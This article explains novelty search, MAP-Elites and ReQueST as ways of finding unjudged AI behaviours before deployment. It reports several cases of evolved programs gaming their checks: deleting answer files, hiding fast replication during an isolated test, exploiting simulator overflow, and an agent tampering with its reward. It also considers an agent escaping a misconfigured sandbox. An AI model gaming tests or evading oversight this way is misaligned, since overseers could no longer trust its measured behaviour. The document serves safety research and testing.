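# Diversity-seeking search for AI behaviours that people have not yet judged

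## Behaviours nobody has judged, and how search finds them

Diversity-seeking search is a family of algorithms that look for many different ways a system can behave, whereas an ordinary optimiser looks for the one that scores best. It grew out of evolutionary computation, which improves programs by copying them with small random changes and selecting among the copies. Researchers in that field wanted robots that could walk in several ways, or a way to solve problems on which ordinary optimisation got stuck. The idea of using it for AI safety came later. An AI system may do things that its designers never imagined and so never allowed or forbade, and a search that collects different behaviours might reveal some of them to people before the system goes into service.

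A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, usually a trained neural network. A behaviour is unjudged if no person, written rule or labelled example has yet marked it acceptable or unacceptable. A reviewer is a person who looks at a behaviour and judges whether it is acceptable.

### What a written test leaves out

Robots now deliver restaurant orders along the pavements of several cities. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, describes robots that drove into bus shelters in Chicago and Valence and shattered the glass panels, injuring no one. After the crashes, Serve Robotics, one of the operators in Chicago, made its robots slow down near shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Then, at the end of August 2026,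 several robots from another operator, Coco, blocked a Chicago pavement. Coco said an error had made several of them reroute at the same moment as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

An engineer who tests such a robot in advance starts from a list of situations somebody has thought of, such as a child stepping out, a kerb that is too high, or a crossing light changing. A test that sends one robot down one pavement cannot produce a pile-up of several robots, however often the engineer repeats it. The engineer can easily add a pile-up test afterwards, but it won't cover other situations that nobody has thought of yet.

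Training can also hide behaviours from reviewers. Suppose a company trains many policies for fast delivery and keeps only the fastest. Its reviewers can watch that policy on any streets they choose, but they never see the policy that came second by riding in traffic, even though a slightly different training run might have put it first. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue from an engineering perspective that a single policy is optimal only under fixed assumptions, and that a walking robot with a damaged leg does better if it can pick another gait from a stored collection.

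A search can vary the robot's policy and keep the street fixed, which shows what behaviours the delivery score permits. It can also keep one finished policy fixed and vary the street, which shows how that particular robot behaves. The algorithms below work for both kinds of search, but only the second examines the robot that a company is about to release.

### Novelty search

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed a search that ignores performance and rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from those already found. They argued that objectives can mislead. A robot rewarded for finishing close to the exit of a maze will tend to settle in the dead end nearest the exit, because the way out begins by leading away from it. A search that scores only closeness to the exit discards the behaviours along that longer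 route, which could serve as stepping stones, stored candidates from which a search reaches a different and better one.

Novelty search replaces that score with the average distance to the nearest earlier behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates closest to it in behaviour, and dist is a measure of difference that the experimenter chooses. If k is 3 and the three nearest behaviours lie 2, 3 and 7 units away, the novelty score is 4. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, a permanent store of candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive is meant to stop the search from repeatedly returning to behaviours it has already found. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and adjusted the threshold for entering the archive, lowering it by 5% if 2,500 evaluations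 passed without a new entry and raising it by 20% if more than four candidates entered in the same period.

Lehman and Stanley put a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze for 400 time steps. A small neural network drove the robot, using six rangefinders and four sensors that showed the direction of the goal. They bred these networks with NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. The conditions differed only in the score that decided which networks reproduced. One condition scored robots by how close to the goal they finished, another by how far they finished from where other robots had finished, and a control assigned random scores. They ran each condition 40 times on each of two maps, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and counted a robot as a solution if it finished within five units of the goal.

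| Map | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium map, novelty search was also about three times faster, averaging 18,274 evaluations against 56,334 for search that aimed for the goal. On the hard map, aiming for the goal worked no better than selecting at random.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, also tested where novelty search breaks down. They removed two outer walls of the hard maze so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-seeking version solved it in 2. Robots could now keep earning novelty by stopping at new empty spots outside, without learning anything about walls. This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to review behaviour, because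 a city offers far more ways to earn novelty without learning anything useful than a walled maze does. Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, make the more general point that as the space of possible behaviours grows, novelty search can keep producing new outcomes, few of which bear on the task.

Results also depend heavily on the descriptor, the measurements or categories a search uses to decide whether two candidates differ. In the maze, the descriptor was only the robot's finishing point, so a robot that drove straight to a corner counted as behaving the same way as one that spun in circles on its way there. Lehman and Stanley also tried recording the robot's position 200 times along the way, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers, and this did not significantly harm performance in the walled maze. Describing each robot only by its distance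 from the goal did significantly harm performance, because it lumps together robots in opposite corners. The success count dropped to 11 of 40.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty alone gives a reviewer no reason to care more about one find than another. Quality-diversity (QD) search looks for a collection of candidates that differ from one another and that each score well compared with similar candidates. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the standard QD algorithm, MAP-Elites, in detail.

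The user makes two choices before it starts. One is the fitness, the score that decides which of two similar candidates to keep. The other is the descriptor, whose dimensions the user cuts into intervals so that they form a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random candidates in the grid and then repeats six steps:

1. Sample: pick a filled cell at random and take the candidate stored there.
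2. Vary: copy that candidate with a small random change.
3. Run: let the copy act, in a simulator or on a real machine.
4. Describe: measure what the copy did, which fixes the cell it belongs to.
5. Compare: if that cell already has an occupant, set the two fitness scores side by side.
6. Store: keep the copy if the cell was empty or the copy scored higher, and otherwise discard it.

Candidates compete only within their own cell, so a slow, heavy robot survives as long as it is the fastest of the slow, heavy ones. Colas and colleagues point out that the two aims therefore don't conflict, because the rule for empty cells preserves new behaviour and the rule for occupied cells improves existing behaviour.

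One of Mouret and Clune's experiments illustrates what a reviewer might gain. They evolved simulated soft robots built from small cubes, scored them by the distance they covered in ten simulated seconds, and sorted them into a 128 by 128 grid by how much of the available space they filled and how much of them was stiff "bone". Every map had a narrow strip of fast robots that filled about 7% of the space. These were upright sheets one cube thick, which outran thicker bodies because of some quirk of the simulator. Mouret and Clune estimated that ordinary optimisation might need hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal this pattern, whereas in the map it "jumps out visually".

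That is an exploit, a way of scoring well on a task's measure without doing what its designers wanted, and people spotted it by looking at a picture. This is an anecdote from a draft that Mouret and Clune called preliminary, and the estimate of hundreds or thousands of runs is a guess. Finding the exploit also took some luck, because they had put body size on one axis out of curiosity. If they had chosen symmetry instead, the thin sheets might have been scattered over the whole map.

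### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers summarise a grid of this kind, and Bendib and colleagues give the definitions in current use:

coverage = number of filled cells ÷ number of cells

QD-score = sum of the fitness values in all filled cells

An empty cell adds nothing to the QD-score. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines coverage as the number of filled cells, and rescales fitness so that the worst candidate in the archive adds 0 to the QD-score and the best adds 1. Without rescaling, filling a cell with a candidate of negative fitness would lower the score. Mouret and Clune instead divide this count by the number of cells that can be filled, because a cell may be empty either because no candidate could land in it or because the search failed to find one that does. The grid doesn't show which reason applies, so an empty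 cell labelled "robot hits pedestrian" doesn't prove that the robot will never hit one.

This example uses an imaginary delivery robot and a 3 by 3 grid, which is small enough to fill by hand. Fitness is a score from 0 to 10 for delivery speed. The descriptor's two dimensions are the share of the trip the robot spends on the road and its smallest distance from any person. The archive starts with two random policies, A and B.

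| Round | Newcomer | On the road | Closest pass | Fitness | Outcome | Coverage | QD-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A | under 10% | over 2 m | 4 | stored | 1/9 | 4 |
| Start | B | under 10% | 1–2 m | 6 | stored | 2/9 | 10 |
| 1 | C, from A | 10–50% | over 2 m | 5 | stored, cell was empty | 3/9 | 15 |
| 2 | D, from B | under 10% | 1–2 m | 8 | replaces B | 3/9 | 17 |
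| 3 | E, from C | over 50% | under 1 m | 3 | stored, cell was empty | 4/9 | 20 |
| 4 | F, from D | under 10% | 1–2 m | 7 | discarded, D scores 8 | 4/9 | 20 |
| 5 | G, from E | over 50% | 1–2 m | 9 | stored, cell was empty | 5/9 | 29 |

After five rounds the archive looks like this:

| Closest pass | Under 10% on the road | 10–50% | Over 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 2 m | A, 4 | C, 5 | empty |
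| 1–2 m | D, 8 | empty | G, 9 |
| Under 1 m | empty | empty | E, 3 |

Round 2 raised the QD-score without changing coverage, and rounds 1, 3 and 5 raised both. E had the worst score and survived only because its cell was empty, but it was the stepping stone to G. An optimiser that kept only the best policy so far would have dropped C and E as soon as they appeared, and would have given the reviewers D, which stays on the pavement. The archive also holds G, which shows that riding in traffic scores higher. If nobody had written a rule about riding in traffic, G is an unjudged behaviour that people can now judge.

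But suppose F was the only one of the seven that parked across wheelchair ramps. It used the road as little as D did and passed people at a similar distance, so the search compared the two and discarded F because it scored one point lower. No reviewer will ever see F, and neither number shows that it was discarded.

Full coverage can also mislead. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) reports maze experiments in which the descriptor was the compass direction a robot mostly faced in each fifth of its trial. With four possible directions, this gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A perfect archive would have scored 1,024,000. Most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs on the smallest maze reached between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three stopped at 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs also filled all 1,024 cells, but many of the cells held robots that faced the required directions in the required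 order while driving around inside a dead end.

### Two neighbouring ideas

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Human red-teamers usually start with an idea of what a failure would look like, but a diversity-seeking search can start without one. This is the method's appeal, and also why most of what it collects may be harmless.

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing things that are new to an observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds that the observer must be able to learn from them. Under its definition, the process always goes on to produce something harder to predict, but seeing more of its history improves the observer's predictions. Television static is not open-ended because it soon holds nothing new. Nor is a television that someone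 keeps switching to random channels, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The definition depends on the observer, so the same archive can be new to one reviewer and familiar to another. Mouret and Clune concede that MAP-Elites cannot be open-ended, since it never adds kinds of cell beyond those the user defined at the start.

### Three claims and five questions

The case for using such searches to review AI systems before deployment rests on three claims, and it needs all of them.

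The search reaches behaviours that matter, but the maze without outer walls shows that a search can keep finding new things indefinitely without finding any worth studying.

Its descriptors separate those behaviours from ordinary ones. F, the ramp-blocker, is what happens when they do not.

A reviewer who sees such a behaviour recognises what is wrong with it with a manageable amount of effort. Bendib and colleagues use a 50 by 50 grid, which can hold 2,500 policies. Watching each one for a minute would take a reviewer almost 42 hours, and a minute may not be enough to notice anything.

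We can tell how far an experiment bears on these claims by asking five questions. The 2008 maze experiment serves as an example, although it was not designed with reviewers in mind.

1. What did the search vary? In the maze, it varied the neural networks that drove the robot. Elsewhere it may be situations, prompts or whole tasks.
2. What counted as different? A different finishing point, whatever the route.
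3. What counted as worth keeping? Novelty above the moving threshold, plus a 0.1% chance for any candidate at all.
4. Who looked at the results, and for how long? Lehman and Stanley did, and they report no viewing time.
5. Was anything found new to the people who looked? Hardly. The surprise was that the search worked so well. The successful robots themselves just drove through the maze to the goal.

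## Exploits found by evolutionary search

The maze robots did what their makers hoped, but evolved programs often do things their makers did not intend. For years researchers mostly shared these stories at conferences, because bugs that ruin an experiment are rarely published. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts from the people involved. Most of the accounts concern ordinary evolution, which breeds from the highest-scoring candidates, so they show what can turn up even when nobody is looking for variety.

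### Four exploits

Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could jump. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. To close this loophole, Krcah instead scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures then scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long thin pole and scored well without jumping, by toppling head first so that their foot swung up into the air.

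GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by making random changes to it and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. The researchers read the code and found that the programs were still broken. One had deleted the answer files, which caused the test to give full marks to it and all the others. In each case, the researchers fixed the problem by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

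Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to see how they coped with a high mutation rate without their also evolving to copy faster. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in an isolated test, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to climb. Ofria eventually realised that his test always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He randomised the inputs, but this helped only partly, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of passing. He finally solved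 the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

This story is probably the most worrying one for anyone who reviews AI systems before release, because selection against a trait produced organisms that hid it during the test. A reviewer who watched only the test would have approved them.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that controls the brakes on an aircraft carrier, where a landing plane hooks onto a cable. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. The evolved controllers produced forces that would have wrecked the plane, but the values were too large for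 the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator registered no force.

### How people noticed

In all four cases, people noticed a strange number before a strange behaviour. The signs were a tenfold jump in scores, full marks for broken programs, a rise in a flat curve, and a hard problem that turned out to be suspiciously easy. An exploit that improved the score by only 5% would not have given anyone a reason to look.

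Recognising an exploit may also take expertise. Marc Schoenauer and his collaborators evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard score from geology. They were delighted with the high scores until an expert saw that the maps showed chaotic piles of rock, which anyone with even slight experience of seismic data would reject.

One of the stories comes from a diversity-seeking search, and there the clue was of another kind. Antoine Cully and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on a simulated six-legged robot. Fitness was walking speed, and the descriptor was the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for 0% on all six feet would stay empty. It filled up, so they watched the video and saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. (The measurements left out the first few tenths of a second, which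 gave the robot time to turn over.)

The elbow-walker was a legitimate solution, and a useful one for a robot with damaged feet. It also shows how a grid can save reviewers time, since they can start with the videos from filled cells they expected to be empty. But this only works if they have an expectation about the cell, and they would not have noticed an odd gait in a cell they expected to be full.

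### What a collection of anecdotes cannot show

Lehman and colleagues invited stories through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection is good evidence that such exploits happen, but almost no evidence of how often, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred.

No one counted the exploits that researchers missed, but one case suggests that people can miss them for a long time. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari version of the 1980s arcade game Q*bert. One player finished the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the platforms blinked and the game kept adding points instead of advancing. The highest known score for such an algorithm rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on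 a different version, had not known of the bug, even though people had played the game for decades.

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. This would be an improvement, but it would still miss anything that nobody noticed. To get a better estimate, someone would have to plant known bugs in a simulator, run the search, and count how many bugs it exploited and how many of those exploits reviewers spotted. Lehman and colleagues also conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, which is plausible, but their collection can't establish this because it is a selection of the best stories.

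### Marple

After evolution accidentally found bugs in his simulator, Feldt concluded that engineers could use it to find bugs deliberately. His later work on this idea helped start a field now called search-based software engineering.

Ofria's colleagues at Michigan State adapted Avida, the platform for evolving digital organisms, to help design software. McKinley, Cheng and colleagues (2008) note that evolution sometimes reveals "unexpected and strikingly clever strategies". Two of them, Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng, then built a tool called Marple to look for behaviour that nobody had specified.

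Engineers often plan software as diagrams that show which states a system can be in and what moves it from one state to another. To check such a model, they usually write down a property they want and use a program to find out whether the model always satisfies it. Marple instead generates properties that the model already has, and developers decide whether they want them.

In a hypothetical example, the engineers of a car's door locks might check the property "whenever the car is moving, the doors are locked". A tool like Marple might instead return "after two failed attempts to unlock, the doors stay locked until the engine restarts". If nobody had planned or prohibited this, it is an unjudged behaviour that the engineers can now judge.

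Digital Evolution Lab's *Harnessing Avida for Systems and Software Engineering* describes the first version, from 2008. Each organism was a small program that assembled logical statements about how the model behaves over time. Two outside tools checked these statements. Hydra translated the model's diagrams into a formal language, and Spin tested whether each statement held. Each statement also received a relevancy value, an estimate of how likely it was to describe unwanted behaviour. Organisms did better if they generated more statements or more relevant ones.

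That score can reward many variations on one relevant property. For the 2010 version, Goldsby and Cheng used novelty search so that the properties covered different regions of the model's possible states. They applied it to the navigation system of an autonomous robot and a door-lock controller from an industrial partner, and found unwanted behaviour in both. Developers could change the model to remove a behaviour the search found or, if they liked it, add it to the requirements.

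Marple makes review unusually easy. A developer reads a sentence instead of watching a video, and because a model checker tests each sentence, the developer only has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. However, Marple needs a diagram of the system's states. A trained neural network doesn't come with one, so testers have to run the network to find out what it does.

### From Lehman's proposal to EvoDriver

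Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, turned this idea into a general proposal. He argued that quality-diversity and open-ended search could supply a wide range of test situations to expose rare failures that ordinary tests tend to miss. He pointed to Marple as work in this spirit and cited an experiment in which a single run of a quality-diversity algorithm produced many different images that an image-recognition network confidently mislabelled. The POET system evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that must cross them, and he suggested that testers could keep the courses and use them to examine a finished policy.

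Software testers also used diversity-seeking search. According to *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), an ordinary search may find all its failures in one small part of the space of possible inputs, and adding novelty search spreads the failures out. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) used MAP-Elites to generate tests for a neural network that drives a car.

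Cheng's group returned to the problem in April 2026, when Sol Zilberman, Kenneth Chan and Cheng presented *EvoDriver*. It tests a self-driving car by evolving the driver of a nearby vehicle. The self-driving car's software stays fixed, so this search examines the system that people would release.

*EvoDriver* uses the self-driving car's response as its descriptor, so it rewards the other driver for drawing out new responses. If it had rewarded strange manoeuvres instead, the search would have filled up with cars swerving and spinning in ways that the self-driving car ignored. Developers also don't have to say in advance what a failure looks like, as they would if they were searching for near-collisions, for example.

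The group ran it in several traffic scenarios, including a merging lane and an angled intersection, and found undesirable behaviour by the self-driving car. Some of these were edge cases that, in their words, "might otherwise not be detected". Finding such cases doesn't show that a standard test would have missed them. Some cases may also be irrelevant, as in the maze without outer walls. A self-driving car may respond in a completely new way to a manoeuvre that no human driver would attempt, and a person still has to sort those cases from the ones worth fixing.

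### Is the search itself dangerous?

An open-ended search could produce something harmful that its designers did not expect. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an ordinary optimiser specifies what the product should do, whereas the designer of an open-ended search specifies only the incentives and the environment, and the products may have little obvious connection to either. For example, biological evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control.

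The historical examples are mixed. Australia released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads caused serious ecological damage and didn't solve the problem. But breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, make a more formal argument. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which something harder to predict always lies ahead. In symbols, for an observer who stops learning at time t, and for every later time s, there must be a still later time u such that

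E[L(Mₜ, Aₛ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)]

Here Mₜ is the observer's model at time t, Aₛ and Aᵤ are the system's outputs at times s and u, and L is the size of the prediction error. If a larger error means the observer thought the output less likely, then the system will always later produce something the observer thought even less likely. So nobody can list its outputs in advance and check that each one is safe.

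This follows from the definition, but an output can be hard to predict and completely harmless. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting, which is a reason to review the system continually instead of once at the start. The argument applies only to open-ended systems. MAP-Elites with a fixed grid is not open-ended, though it can still fill a cell with a harmful output.

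Sheth and colleagues also propose that a system can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once. They acknowledge the opposing views that today's systems are too weak to do much damage and that heavy constraints would stifle progress. They list red-teaming as a promising use of open-ended search.

The safety measure that Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery doesn't suit review very well. Its goal is to find good candidates without trying a catastrophic one, and they suggest a benchmark in which a search collects as many new policies as it can without running a robot into a wall. A reviewer wants to see the policy that hits the wall, so someone has to decide where to let the robot crash.

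### Does simulation contain the risk?

The usual safeguard is to run the search in simulation. Lehman notes that an exploit there may waste little more than the experimenter's time and effort. Sheth and colleagues also recommend faithful simulations, sealed off from the world, for systems whose actions could have catastrophic consequences. This seems right for a maze or a simulated car, because no one gets hurt.

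One weakness of simulation, shown by two of the older anecdotes, is that an evolved program can affect the software around its task. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files was supposed to affect only its own output. In a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The damage was trivial in both cases.

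The other weakness is that the search may find faults in the simulator instead of the system. Feldt's controllers would have failed on a real carrier. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to come from the move from simulation to reality, and they suggest a simple way to imitate that move, which is to train in a crude simulator and then test in a more accurate one. Reviewers could likewise retest exploits in a second simulator and discard those that depend on the first one's bugs. This wouldn't reveal a danger that both simulators leave out.

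AI agents that use computers are tested on real computers, and only the configuration of the test environment separates these from everyone else's. If somebody connects that environment to the internet by mistake, an agent told to break into a simulated server could break into a real one.

A diversity-seeking search could make such a mistake worse. Novelty search rewards behaviour that differs from earlier finds, and an agent that reaches a real server has done something no agent inside the sandbox has done. The search would probably store that agent and breed from it. Anyone who runs such a search on agents with computer access therefore needs to check the network connections before the run and throughout it.

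## ReQueST and questions about hypothetical behaviour

People can judge a behaviour before any agent carries it out if a program can show them what it would look like. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method based on this idea. ReQueST generates short sequences of behaviour inside a learned model of the environment, and a person labels them. The labels train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a behaviour. An agent enters the real environment only after this training, and it picks the actions with the highest predicted rating.

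Reddy and colleagues wanted to train an agent safely, and a reviewer wants to find out what could go wrong, but both have to choose which of the many possible behaviours a person should judge. ReQueST uses four criteria to choose them, one of which is novelty, and Reddy and colleagues measured the effect of removing each one.

### The loop

1. Record how the environment responds to actions. Reddy and colleagues let an agent act at random.
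2. Train a world model on the recordings, so that it predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
3. Synthesise a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, that scores highly on one of the four aims below.
4. Ask a person to label each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the person is satisfied.
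7. Deploy an agent that uses the world model to predict the results of its actions and the reward model to choose among them.

The reward model consists of several neural networks, four in these experiments, which start from different random settings and train on the same labels. Each network estimates the probability that a step is good, unsafe or neutral. The program averages these estimates across the networks, multiplies the average for each label by a fixed value, and adds the results. In one task a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe therefore gets 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is lower than the score for a neutral step.

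Reddy and colleagues suggest that the person stop once the behaviours with the highest and lowest predicted rewards look right, and once the cases that confuse the reward model are hard for the person too. Checking hypothetical behaviours is a safer way to find mistakes in a reward model than deploying an agent and watching what it does.

The program optimises the trajectories directly instead of taking them from a policy. Those with high predicted reward are probably closest to what the deployed agent will do, since the agent plans with the same two models. A trajectory chosen for novelty may show something the agent would never do.

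### Four aims for a query

A query is a trajectory that the program shows to the person. ReQueST produces a separate query for each aim:

- Uncertainty queries show behaviour on which the networks disagree most, because a label there is likely to change the reward model.
- High-reward queries show what the reward model rates best. If the person disagrees, they have caught an exploit before deployment.
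- Low-reward queries show what the reward model rates worst, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour that ordinary recordings rarely contain.
- Novelty queries show behaviour far from everything labelled so far, whatever its predicted reward. Reddy and colleagues expected these to help most at the start, when the networks' disagreement doesn't yet mean much.

The novelty score of a trajectory τ is its average distance from the labelled trajectories τ′ in the set D:

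novelty(τ) = (1/|D|) × Σ d(τ, τ′)

d(τ, τ′) = −(1/(|τ| × |τ′|)) × Σ exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖)

The sum in the second line runs over every pair of a state s from τ and a state s′ from τ′, and |τ| is the number of states in τ. The function f is an encoder. In the tasks with images, it is a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. A pair of identical states contributes −1, while pairs one, three and five units apart contribute −0.37, −0.05 and −0.007. Moving away from a labelled state therefore changes the contribution a lot at close range and hardly at all further out. Novelty search, by contrast, uses the plain distance to the nearest few behaviours.

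The encoder acts as the descriptor here. It learns to reconstruct images, and nobody tells it which differences matter to people.

### Realism against information

A trajectory that maximises one of these scores may be impossible or make no sense to a person. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism and picks the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

where J is the score for the chosen aim, p(τ) is how probable the trajectory is under the learned model, and λ is the weight on realism. At λ = 0 the program can show anything that the encoder can represent. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for the opposite extreme, where each state must be the one the world model predicts from the state before.

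The best weight was an intermediate value for recognising handwritten digits, λ = 0 for a navigation task, and λ = ∞ for a car-racing game. In the racing game at λ = 0, the novelty query moved towards the white void at the edge of the map, much as the maze robots wandered off once the outer walls were gone. The racing queries were at first incomprehensible even at a high weight, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each one from a real recorded frame and restrict the optimisation further.

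A heavy weight on realism filters out nonsense, but it also filters out rare events, which a reviewer may need to see.

### Three tests

In the digit task, the program requested labels for images of handwritten digits. The baseline could request labels only for images of 5 to 9, and the final test used only 0 to 4. ReQueST could synthesise any digit, because its image model had been trained on all ten digits.

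In the navigation task, an agent moved around a square that contained a goal region and a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right during the test, with the trap between it and the goal. In Car Racing, a video game seen from above, driving on new road was good, leaving the road was unsafe, and driving on road already covered was neutral.

ReQueST's strongest result was in the navigation task, where its reward model learned to recognise 100% of unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two baselines that collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment. One baseline followed the current reward model and the other acted at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

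Much of that gap comes from the design of the task. The baselines started far from the trap and rarely reached it, so their queries rarely covered it, whereas each ReQueST query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. When Reddy and colleagues let a baseline query random points in the same way, ReQueST still learned faster, but this supports a much more modest claim. When the digit and navigation tests used the same conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than the original baselines and sometimes did worse.

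The navigation task also gives the clearest example of an exploit caught in advance. The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations, which showed neutral states in the lower left and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. It therefore predicted even higher rewards further up and to the right. An agent that maximised this predicted reward would have gone past the goal. The early high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal.

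In all three tasks, a program simulated the user and supplied the labels, so the labels had no errors from fatigue or inattention. The experiment therefore shows that the search can reveal a reward model's mistake, but not that a person would recognise a subtler one.

### What novelty added

Reddy and colleagues removed one aim at a time to find out how much each contributed. The digit task used only uncertainty and novelty queries, because predicted reward means little when the agent makes a single classification.

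| Task | No uncertainty queries | No high-reward queries | No low-reward queries | No novelty queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | worse | not used | not used | worse early, better later |
| Navigation | worse | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Car Racing | smaller effect | smaller effect | largest drop | smaller effect |

With images of digits, novelty queries helped when there were few labels, but later they wasted labels on grainier images of the same few digits. These images were far from earlier ones according to the formula.

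In the navigation task, novelty queries went to the corners of the map. These helped show that the goal and the trap were small and didn't extend that far, but the reward model evidently learned enough from the other queries alone.

In Car Racing, the novelty queries showed the car standing still, which was unusual because nearly all the recordings showed it moving. The low-reward queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible. These mattered most because the recordings contained few unsafe states.

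This is fairly discouraging for anyone who hopes that novelty alone will direct reviewers to what matters. But the ablation measured how good the reward model or its agent became, and a reviewer may care more about a single surprising behaviour than about average accuracy. Removing one aim at a time also understates that aim's value if another can substitute for it. Each result came from only three random seeds.

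### Real people as labellers

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent moved through a 3D arena and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, its reward depended on the distance between two blocks, so it could tamper with the reward by pushing the blocks.

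Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each to supply recordings for the world model. Labelling took another ten hours. The labeller watched each clip, which lasted 50 steps, or less than a second of play, and drew a curve to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. Rahtz and colleagues say this took about 90 seconds per clip, although 700 clips in ten hours works out at 51 seconds each.

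The resulting agents were much safer. In the cliff version, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard agent that learned by trial and error, and all of ReQueST's falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on, but it then ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. In the version with blocks, only ReQueST managed the task. The standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could and kept its reward permanently high.

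The program used random actions for the first 500 clips and optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward in the other 200. Rahtz and colleagues used no novelty or uncertainty queries, so their experiment does not test whether novelty helps real labellers. Their contractors also had written instructions to mark the edge and the blocks as bad, whereas a reviewer of unjudged behaviour would have to make a new rule.

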